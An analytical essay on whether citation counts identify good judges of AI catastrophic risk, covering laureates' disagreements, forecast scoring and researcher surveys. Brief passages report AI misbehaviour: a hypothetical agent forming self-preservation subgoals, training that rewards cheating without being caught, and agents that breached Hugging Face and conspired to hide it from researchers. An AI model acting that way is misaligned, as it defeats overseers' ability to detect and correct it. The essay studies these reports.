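# Are Citation Counts a Good Way to Choose Who Judges AI Catastrophic Risk?

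## Who gets asked about AI catastrophe, and what good judgment means

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Some of the danger comes from people who would misuse the technology, and some from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, in which someone asks an AI agent to cut carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But Hinton worries that even a smart system might work out subgoals of its own, such as keeping itself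 running, and treat people as an obstacle to them.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past records, as an insurer does with house fires. Anyone who needs a probability has to ask people for one. Governments drafting laws, journalists and survey teams can usually ask only a few people, so they have to decide whom to ask.

Citation rank is an easy way to choose whom to ask, because anyone can look up a researcher's citation count in a few minutes. That count is the number of times other publications refer to the researcher's work. The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, and someone with a single paper that 10,000 others cite has an h-index of 1. Public prominence, by contrast, is how visible a person is outside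 their field, through media coverage, prizes, lists or followers.

Examples of the argument from citations are easy to find. The CBS News report *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (24 November 2026) opens by introducing Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, as the most cited living scientist and the most cited computer scientist of all time, with a link to an online citation ranking. The opening does not explain why the ranking should make readers heed his warning, but that seems to be why the ranking is there. Researchers have reasoned similarly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the views of "the best experts" and made the 100 most cited living AI authors one of the four groups they polled.

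More often the credential is a prize or a nickname, which reflects prominence and is only loosely related to citation rank. Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026 and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. Ma's account introduces him by his Nobel Prize and the title "godfather of AI". Reporters use similar credentials for people with the opposite view. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) covers Yann LeCun's argument that an AI takeover is science fiction, presents him as a world-renowned AI scholar, and ends by mentioning his Turing Award.

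### Three laureates who disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. All three have very high citation counts. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

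In July 2025 Hinton estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a record of a public interview. In the second week of September 2026, he said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he thought it would be foolish to say 1%, but he also said that nobody knows how to make a good estimate, since people have never dealt with a technology that might soon be smarter than they are. He had once placed the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

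The 20% and 10% figures came from different questions, so the drop does not show that concern has fallen. Catastrophic harm is a wider category than extinction, and the more recent question covered one decade, while the older one covered two.

Bengio has recently argued more from mechanisms and incidents than from percentages. In a blog post of 11 September 2026, he wrote that current systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways (summarised in 董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). He added that companies' efforts to fix misalignment may only hide it, because their training rewards and selects systems that cheat without getting caught. A few days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua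 Bengio*, 2026). Later that month he, Hinton and scientists at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). By late November he was telling CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

LeCun told Forlini, in an interview published on 1 October 2026, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul on 12 October, 박 reports, he argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. His argument most relevant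 to takeover is that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take charge. According to Stan's account of their warning, Hinton, Bengio and the company scientists expect nearly the opposite once AI does the research that improves AI.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun interpret the same events differently. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton points out that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then conspired to hide what they had done from the human researchers. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls the year's security incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. LeCun thinks the agents did what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were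 "leaky and horribly designed", and he calls such incidents "totally preventable". All three accept that the containment failed. They disagree about whether better engineering would keep working against more capable systems, which cannot be determined from this incident.

Asking the most cited scientist leads to Bengio and a warning, but asking a Turing laureate lets the person choosing get whichever answer they want. The three laureates who developed the same technology split two to one, which is a majority of a very small sample. Looking for a disinterested party doesn't help much either, because both sides have a stake in the debate. LeCun chairs an AI company, AMI Labs, and says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to build trustworthy AI.

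The disagreement extends well beyond these three. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often judge risk very differently. Language models wrote most of the review's text, which researchers then checked and revised. The conclusion comes from a reading of the field, not an experiment, but it fits the three laureates well.

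### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Comparing these people's judgment requires a way to measure it. Forecasting researchers look for two properties. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on a fifth of days, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

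The Brier score puts both properties into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take ten events, of which two happen, and three forecasters who each give the same probability every time.

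| Forecast for every event | Squared gap, each of the 2 that happened | Squared gap, each of the 8 that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The forecaster who says 20% is right about the overall rate and scores best of the three. The one who says 0% misses both events but still beats the one who says 60%, who gives a high probability to eight events that never happen. None of the three discriminates at all. A fourth forecaster says 50% for four of the events, including the two that happen, and 0% for the other six. Her score is 4 × 0.25 ÷ 10, or 0.10. She is as well calibrated as the forecaster who says 20%, since half of her 50% events happened and none of her 0% events did. Her improvement from 0.16 to 0.10 therefore comes entirely from discrimination.

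For each of those four events, one perfectly calibrated forecaster says 20% and another says 50%. So disagreement over a single case does not prove that either person is a poor judge in general, because one of them may know more about that case. But this explains less of the disagreement among the laureates, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have much the same knowledge and have watched the same incidents.

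The example also shows how little the Brier score penalizes a person who dismisses rare events. If one event in a hundred happens, saying 0% every time scores 0.0100 and saying 1% every time scores 0.0099. A regulator would care a great deal about the difference between those two forecasters when the rare event is a disaster.

Extinction is an even worse test, so we cannot choose judges for this question by waiting to see who was right. For the sake of the arithmetic, LeCun's position can be treated as a probability of zero and Hinton's as 10% over a decade. If the decade passes safely, LeCun's Brier score is 0 and Hinton's is 0.01. That outcome was certain on one view and 90% likely on the other, so it should barely move anyone who was undecided between them. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

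A person's forecasts on other questions can be scored once those questions are settled, and these scored forecasts make up a track record. It takes many of them before luck averages out. Statements such as "we're racing towards huge dangers" and "not worried at all" can't be scored, however sound they may be, because they give no probability, no date and no event that would settle them. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting as a field.

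### Knowledge, accuracy and authority

People who point to a scientist's citations as a reason to listen tend to conflate three claims: that highly cited AI scientists know more about AI, that they judge new kinds of risk more accurately, and that they have more public authority.

It is easy to grant that people who developed the methods current systems use know more about AI than most, and their public authority is also plain. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, coverage quickly turned to who agreed with him. Chivers (2026) reported the endorsements within days in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and 凤凰网 describes the *Newsnight* presenter's astonishment that Hinton broadly shared Coxon's view. An expert's authority can also lead others to state an estimate more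 firmly than the expert did. According to the summary line above 董's article, Hinton puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but in the article itself he says only that 10% is not unreasonable.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10% estimate has no scientific basis and is a famous scientist's personal intuition, which badly distorts public understanding when presented as authoritative (澎湃新闻, *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿*, 2026). Huang sells the chips AI runs on, so he is hardly a neutral critic. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) quotes him calling doom predictions "hurtful", which is a complaint about their effects, not their accuracy. Still, his point about intuition is fair, and Hinton had more or less conceded it on *Newsnight*. It applies equally to LeCun's confidence that a sudden takeover cannot happen.

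The claim about accuracy is the one that matters for choosing judges, and it does not follow from the other two. There is a good case for it, because someone who understands how these systems learn can rule out scenarios that a layperson would find plausible, and can notice early when a capability arrives. But the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how well companies secure their systems, what attackers attempt and how quickly governments react, and a career in neural networks teaches little about those. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) similarly separates what Coxon could report about opinion inside the companies from what lay outside his expertise. He complains that the media too rarely make this distinction. Bengio gives another reason to listen to people like Coxon, their access, which citation counts do not measure. Scientists at the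 leading companies, he says, often see risks months before the public sees the model.

A fair test of the claim that highly cited scientists forecast more accurately needs to compare them with ordinary domain experts, meaning people with training and published or professional work in the field a question belongs to. Highly cited scientists might easily forecast better than the general public but no better than domain experts with a tenth of their citations. In that case, it would be worth looking for experts, but ranking them by citations would add nothing.

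## Surveys of AI researchers: whether the most cited answer differently

Choosing judges by citation count changes what a government hears only if highly cited AI researchers answer differently from their less cited colleagues. Several surveys of AI researchers make it possible to check this. Most ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all work, will arrive and how it will turn out for humanity. Each survey defines HLMI differently, so a gap between groups within one survey is more informative than a gap between two surveys.

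### The 100 most cited against three other groups

Müller and Bostrom emailed their survey to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group was 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. The second was 111 participants in a pair of Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body of about 250 published researchers. The fourth, which they called TOP100, was the 100 living AI authors with the most citations in all years, according to the database Microsoft Academic Search.

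They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. Then, assuming HLMI would exist at some point, they divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

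| Group | Replies | Mean chance of "extremely bad" | Mean chance of "on balance bad" or worse | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 8% | 21% | 2050 | 2072 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 19% | 2050 | 2097 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% | 36% | 2040 | 2073 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 18% | 35% | 2048 | 2092 |
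| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 31% | 2040 | 2081 |

The 29 highly cited researchers who replied put the chance of existential catastrophe at a third of what the AGI audience gave, so the choice of experts mattered a great deal. But the highly cited researchers' answers were very close to those of the Greek association, most of whose members presumably had far fewer citations. The two groups differed by two percentage points on catastrophe and gave the same median year. The highly cited researchers gave a median chance of 50% that machines would greatly surpass people at most professions within 30 years of HLMI, close to the Greek researchers' 55% and well below the AGI audience's 90%.

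This is the closest the survey comes to comparing famous experts with ordinary ones, and it suggests that citation rank made little difference. The larger split is between the two conference audiences and everyone else. Müller and Bostrom call it a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, although by their own description the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. A simpler explanation is that people who travel to a conference on general AI already take the idea seriously. The survey can't show whether they worry because they have thought about it more or attend because they were already worried. The Thessaloniki group is an odd case because many of its members doubted that AI would progress easily, yet the group still gave catastrophe an 18% chance. They were answering on the assumption that HLMI would exist, and a person can think a machine is unlikely but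 would be dangerous.

The two groups differ less on dates than they appear to from the medians. The TOP100 median is ten years later than the AGI audience's, but the means are a year apart. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pull a mean upwards. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 110 years among the TOP100 respondents and 144 years in the AGI audience, so the ten-year gap between the medians is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

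One question allows a rough check against later events. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks, which later became the dominant approach. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a brain, which 46% of the AGI audience chose and none of the TOP100 did. So far, the most cited researchers have been right to leave it out, since it plays no part in current systems. There is no sign that they favored neural networks more than the other groups did, though with only 29 of them, the survey could have detected only a large difference.

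### What response rates and conference ties do to the figures

The pooled figures depend heavily on who replied. The AGI audience made up a fifth of the people invited and 42% of the replies, because 65% of them answered, against 10% of the Greek association. Suppose that everyone had replied and that the missing people had answered like the rest of their group. The pooled mean for existential catastrophe would then be

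(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) ÷ 549 ≈ 12%

instead of 18%. The pooled median of 2040 is likewise the AGI audience's own median, and every other group gave 2048 or later. When Müller and Bostrom write that "the experts" see a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, they are mostly reporting two conference audiences, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies. (They also counted a person who belonged to two groups once in each.)

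Those two audiences had a connection to the people running the survey. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. Most of the Greek and TOP100 researchers would probably not have known them. The letter to the TOP100 said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which gave a professor who thought the subject silly an easy reason to delete the letter. To counter this, it included a request for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That didn't persuade Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

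This kind of distortion is called non-response bias, and it occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom tested for it by randomly picking 17 TOP100 researchers and 11 Thessaloniki participants who hadn't responded and urging them to do so by personal email. Three people responded. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the concern that non-respondents expect it later. But two people are too few to show much, and the reported comparison covers only dates, while the groups had differed most on catastrophe.

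The 8% mean is fragile for the same reason. With 29 replies, one person switching from a 0% to a 100% chance of catastrophe would raise it by 3.4 points. Replies from a few alarmed or complacent researchers among the 71 who didn't respond could have changed the mean substantially.

### The 2016 dispute over who counts as an expert

AI researchers had disagreed about the danger for decades. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom recount that, among those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

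In 2016 the argument turned to whose opinion should count. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, complained that Bostrom's book relied on surveys for its dates. He then ran his own poll, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main professional association for AI, emailed 193 of its fellows on his behalf. Fellows are researchers it honours for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The poll's only question was when we will achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

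Etzioni concluded that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, and he called the fellows "the people who should really know". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had inferred a lack of concern from the answer "more than 25 years", which he treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer in the poll himself and was still worried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same logic, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change.

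They also countered the appeal to eminent researchers by citing Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that AI's effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

It was correct to say that Etzioni had confused when AI would arrive with how dangerous it would be, because concern about AI never required a belief that it would arrive soon. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) had already predicted HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, and called for early safety research because that research would take decades. But Dafoe and Russell's statistic adds two answers together, and one of them, "on balance bad", could mean a future well short of catastrophe. The same respondents gave catastrophe alone a mean probability of 8%.

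Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on judging AI risk from data, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni treated a professional honour as a reason to believe his respondents' answers, and his critics treated citation counts the same way, but neither side gave evidence that its group forecasts well. The two groups' answers barely conflict. The TOP100 respondents' median was 2050 for HLMI, with an even chance of superintelligence in the 30 years after that, so most of them would probably also have ticked "more than 25 years".

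### Citations and seniority among conference authors

Comparing researchers within one population is a better test of citation rank because it separates the effect of rank from the effect of conference ties. Three surveys of authors at the leading machine learning conferences allow this comparison.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted all 1,634 researchers who published at two 2015 conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied in mid-2016. The survey used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the respondents gave it a 50% chance within 45 years. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each of several factors shifted the answers while the others stayed fixed. These factors included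 gender, citations, years since starting a PhD, the region of the respondent's undergraduate degree and the wording of the question.

Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI. A researcher one standard deviation above average on citations (measured on a logarithmic scale) expected HLMI to take about 10% less time, but the 95% uncertainty range runs from roughly 30% less to 17% more, which is consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction. Region made a far bigger difference. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with undergraduate degrees from North America.

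*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise in 2019 with authors from the 2018 conferences. It defined HLMI as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Combined, the 289 usable forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Citations again had no significant effect. The estimate was that more cited researchers expected HLMI very slightly later, the opposite direction from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed authors from six publication venues in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies. It divided respondents into quarters by citation count, and separately by time in the field, and neither division had a significant effect on when they expected HLMI.

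| Fieldwork | Team | Effect of citations on HLMI dates | Effect of seniority on HLMI dates | Citations of people who did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | −0.10 (standard error 0.13) | +0.10 (standard error 0.13) | Mean of 4,528, against 2,741 for respondents |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | +0.08 (standard error 0.11) | −0.07 (standard error 0.09) | Mean h-index of 19.7, against 14.4 for respondents |
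| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Not significant across four groups | Not significant across four groups | Authors with 1,000 or more citations replied at 69% of the average rate |

In the first two rows, a negative number means an earlier date. All four estimates are smaller in magnitude than their standard errors, so they are indistinguishable from zero. The 2023 citation comparison covers only 229 people, fewer than the headline figure.

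Three null results are fairly good evidence that citations don't affect timelines much among ordinary conference authors. They are weaker evidence about scientists with the standing of Hinton or Bengio. The top quarter of a conference's authors includes many successful professors unknown to journalists, and too few people at the very top reply to surveys to be analysed separately. The best evidence about that group is still Müller and Bostrom's 29 replies.

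A panel chosen by citation ranking could still lean towards later dates for HLMI because of its members' region rather than their citation counts. The TOP100 list was weighted towards researchers in the United States, and in 2016 researchers with North American degrees gave much later dates than those with Asian ones. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019, though they warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of tests they ran. In 2023 respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

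### Estimates of catastrophe

Zhang and colleagues checked whether researchers who expected HLMI to go badly also gave different dates for its arrival, and found no link (coefficient −0.03, standard error 0.12). That supports Dafoe and Russell against Etzioni, since a respondent's date is almost no guide to how worried they are. It also means that the null results on dates don't automatically carry over to risk.

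The direct evidence on risk itself comes mainly from the 2023 survey. Asked about the long-run effect of HLMI, respondents gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues report that seniority had little effect on this estimate. They also matched a sample of respondents to public data on gender, region, citations and employer, and found that most of these characteristics had no significant association with views on the arrival or outcome of HLMI. The exceptions they name are region and gender, with women expecting less extreme outcomes in both directions.

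Respondents who had thought more about AI risks did give higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, which matches the AGI audience's 24% in the older survey. Reading the arguments may convince people, in which case the most thoughtful respondents are the best informed and a busy, highly cited professor's 5% is partly a first reaction. Alternatively, people who already fear AI may be more likely to keep reading about it. Telling these explanations apart would take something like an experiment in which researchers give the arguments to randomly chosen people and record how their estimates change. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with AI safety and HLMI timelines.

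For someone choosing judges, this finding is more useful than the null result on citations. Two researchers with the same h-index can differ greatly in how much time they have spent thinking about catastrophe. In 2023 only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

### Missing replies and the wording of questions

In all three surveys, highly cited researchers were less likely to reply. In 2016, the people who did not reply had on average 65% more citations than those who did, a substantial gap even though the survey team describes the differences between the two groups as small. In 2019, a third of respondents were still PhD students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. The surveys therefore underrepresent highly cited researchers. This matters little if the highly cited researchers who did not reply think like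 those who did. The null results offer some reassurance on that point, but nobody has checked this directly.

The later teams worked harder than Müller and Bostrom to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who took part. Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and goals out of their 2016 invitation. In 2023 they described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they paid each participant $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. The rate was still only 15%, which is not unusual for a survey sent to about 20,000 people.

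The questions in a survey can influence the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president and one of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey, argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's results give his objection some support. Depending on which of three extinction questions respondents saw, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% on the general question about good and bad outcomes. But the median was 5% or 10% on every question, so the wording changed how concerned respondents were but did not create their concern. All four questions mention extinction, though, so none shows what researchers would say unprompted.

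Question wording changed forecasts far more than citations did in any of these surveys. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by certain years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that their respondents do not forecast accurately across the range of questions.

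The 2023 answers also predate three years of very fast progress in AI, so they are a better guide to how groups of researchers compare than to what researchers think now.

Even a perfectly worded survey that everyone answered would show only whether the choice of experts changes the answer. In 2016, researchers with Asian degrees said 30 years and those with North American degrees said 74. At least one group must be badly wrong, but the survey can't show which. We will eventually learn which date was closer, but not whether 8% or 24% was the better estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who prefers the 8% because it came from more-cited researchers is assuming that those researchers are more accurate, and none of these surveys tested that.

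## What citations record

Authors cite earlier publications to credit an idea, borrow a method, point readers to background, dispute a result, or please a reviewer who may have written the cited paper. A citation count adds all of these together. The surveys did not test accuracy, so the case for preferring highly cited judges is indirect. It rests on the claims that a high count is a sign of scientific skill and that scientific skill helps a person judge what AI might do. The strength of this case depends first on what else makes counts rise.

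### How a count grows

Two papers of equal quality can end up with very different citation counts because their fields grow at different speeds. Suppose every paper has 30 references, all to papers published in the same field four years earlier. If the field publishes the same number of papers each year, the average paper gets 30 citations. If its output doubles every two years, four times as many papers cite each year's work, and the average paper gets 120. Early papers in a fast-growing field gain even more, since later authors have few older papers on a topic to cite.

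A field's size mostly affects the counts of its most-cited papers, because a large field has more authors who could all cite the same paper. Bengio co-wrote a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks compete until one produces convincing images. It has 105,000 citations, compared with 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity, according to Semafor's *AI 'Godfather' hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025). Physicists also no longer cite Einstein's paper when they use relativity, because every reader knows where the theory came from.

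Papers that describe a tool do especially well, since people cite a tool each time they use it. The list of the most cited scientists in ResearchBoard's *Find scientists by name, topic, country, field or university* shows this clearly. It uses OpenAlex, an open index of more than 250 million papers, and these were some of the totals in late November 2026:

| Place | Scientist | Citations | Best-known work |
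|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Douglas Altman | 1,014,877 | Medical statistics and guidelines for reporting trials |
| 2 | David Moher | 920,843 | Guidelines for reporting trials and reviews |
| 3 | Ahmedin Jemal | 857,015 | Regular reports of cancer statistics |
| 4 | Yoshua Bengio | 756,711 | Neural networks |
| 5 | Kaiming He | 747,191 | Neural networks for recognising images |
| 7 | Geoffrey Hinton | 686,730 | Neural networks |
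| 11 | Ilya Sutskever | 574,988 | Neural networks |
| 13 | Ross Girshick | 547,981 | Software methods for finding objects in images |

On the day of the listing, the scientists gaining citations fastest were Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who devised a popular method for analysing interviews. Each gained about 3,000 in a day, compared with 1,878 for Bengio. Citation totals mostly show how many people work in a field and use what these scientists made. They don't show that Braun and Clarke understand the future of AI better than Bengio does, or that Bengio understands cancer better than Jemal's closest rivals.

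Deep learning had nearly everything that raises citation counts. It was a small field that grew enormously after 2012, and its leading papers describe methods that other people could use. Scientific American's *'Godfather of AI' Breaks Major Science Research Record* (2025) reports that eight of the ten most cited papers of this century are about machine learning, and that Kaiming He is an author of the most cited one. Free software helps too. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) compares papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and finds that those with public code have more than twice as many citations on average as those without. This doesn't show that the code caused the difference, since stronger teams may also be more willing to share, but it fits the pattern for tools.

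Co-authorship also inflates totals, because databases usually give every author full credit for every citation. Research Outreach, a magazine in which academics explain their work, gives the example of a paper with ten authors and 100 citations, which adds 1,000 citations to their combined totals. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun co-wrote a review of deep learning for *Nature*. Every paper that cites it adds one citation to each of the three, raising the totals on both sides of their disagreement about AI risk.

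Citation totals and h-indexes also favour people with long careers, because they can only rise, even after a researcher retires. And citations attract more citations. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists give eminent colleagues more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He named this the "Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Reference lists then compound the difference. If one paper starts by chance with 10 citations and an equally good one with 5, and each existing citation leads to half a new one a year, after five years the papers have about 76 and 38, and the gap between them has grown from 5 citations to 38.

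Even Bengio's status as the most cited living scientist depends on the database used. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025), an announcement by the Montreal AI institute he founded, is based on Google Scholar, which also counts citations in books and in preprints posted anywhere online. On OpenAlex he has a quarter fewer citations than the million he had passed on Google Scholar a year earlier, and he ranks behind Moher and Jemal. ResearchBoard's list has its own mistakes (it places Hinton at Microsoft), so neither ranking is definitive.

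### Counts compared with awards and expert opinion

Citation counts still have some connection with ability, because good work attracts citations. One way to estimate the connection is to compare counts with another sign of merit. Koltun and Hafner (2021) used awards for this in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, collected their papers from two databases, and checked which of them had won distinctions such as a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or membership of a national academy. About three quarters had none. For each year they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of awards, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair of researchers in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated,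 and −1 if one reverses the other.

In physics, on data from the Scopus database, the agreement between h-index and awards was between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and fell to 0.00 by 2019, when a higher h-index no longer went with more awards among these thousand physicists. Physics is an extreme case because giant collaborations list every member on every paper. The most cited physicists averaged 952 co-authors per paper in 2019, up from 78 in 1994. But averaged across all fields and both databases, agreement also fell, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, and it declined even when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors. AI may be moving in the same direction, since companies' technical reports on large models now often have hundreds of authors.

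Koltun and Hafner fixed part of the decline simply by dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index. Their measure, called h-frac, had an agreement with awards of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. So citations do carry information about standing among scientists, and the usual way of counting loses some of it.

However, awards are an imperfect yardstick. Prize committees may look at citations, which would make the agreement too high, and prizes come late, so a scientist whose count shot up in the 2010s may not have won any yet. This delay does not explain everything, because the h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead (0.32 for predictions from 2004, 0.24 from 2014). The sample also matters, because the thousand most cited people in a field all have strong records, and any measure will separate them less well than it separates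 a professor from a new student. But that narrow sample is the relevant one for choosing the most cited of the already eminent.

Other studies compare citations with the opinions of experts who read the work. Research Outreach describes how Lawrence Smolinsky, a mathematician at Louisiana State University, and his colleagues did this for mathematics. Between 1993 and 2004, the journal *Mathematical Reviews* gave featured reviews to papers it considered especially important, and 734 of these had citation counts in the Web of Science database. In the same period, 1,559 mathematics papers gained more than 100 citations. Only about 122 papers were in both groups, which is 7.83% of the highly cited papers and 16.62% of the featured ones.

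Smolinsky's team considers the relationship negligible, which seems too strong. Papers with over 100 citations must have been a small fraction of the mathematics published in those years, so 16.62% is probably well above chance. But someone using citation counts to find the papers experts valued most would still have missed five out of six.

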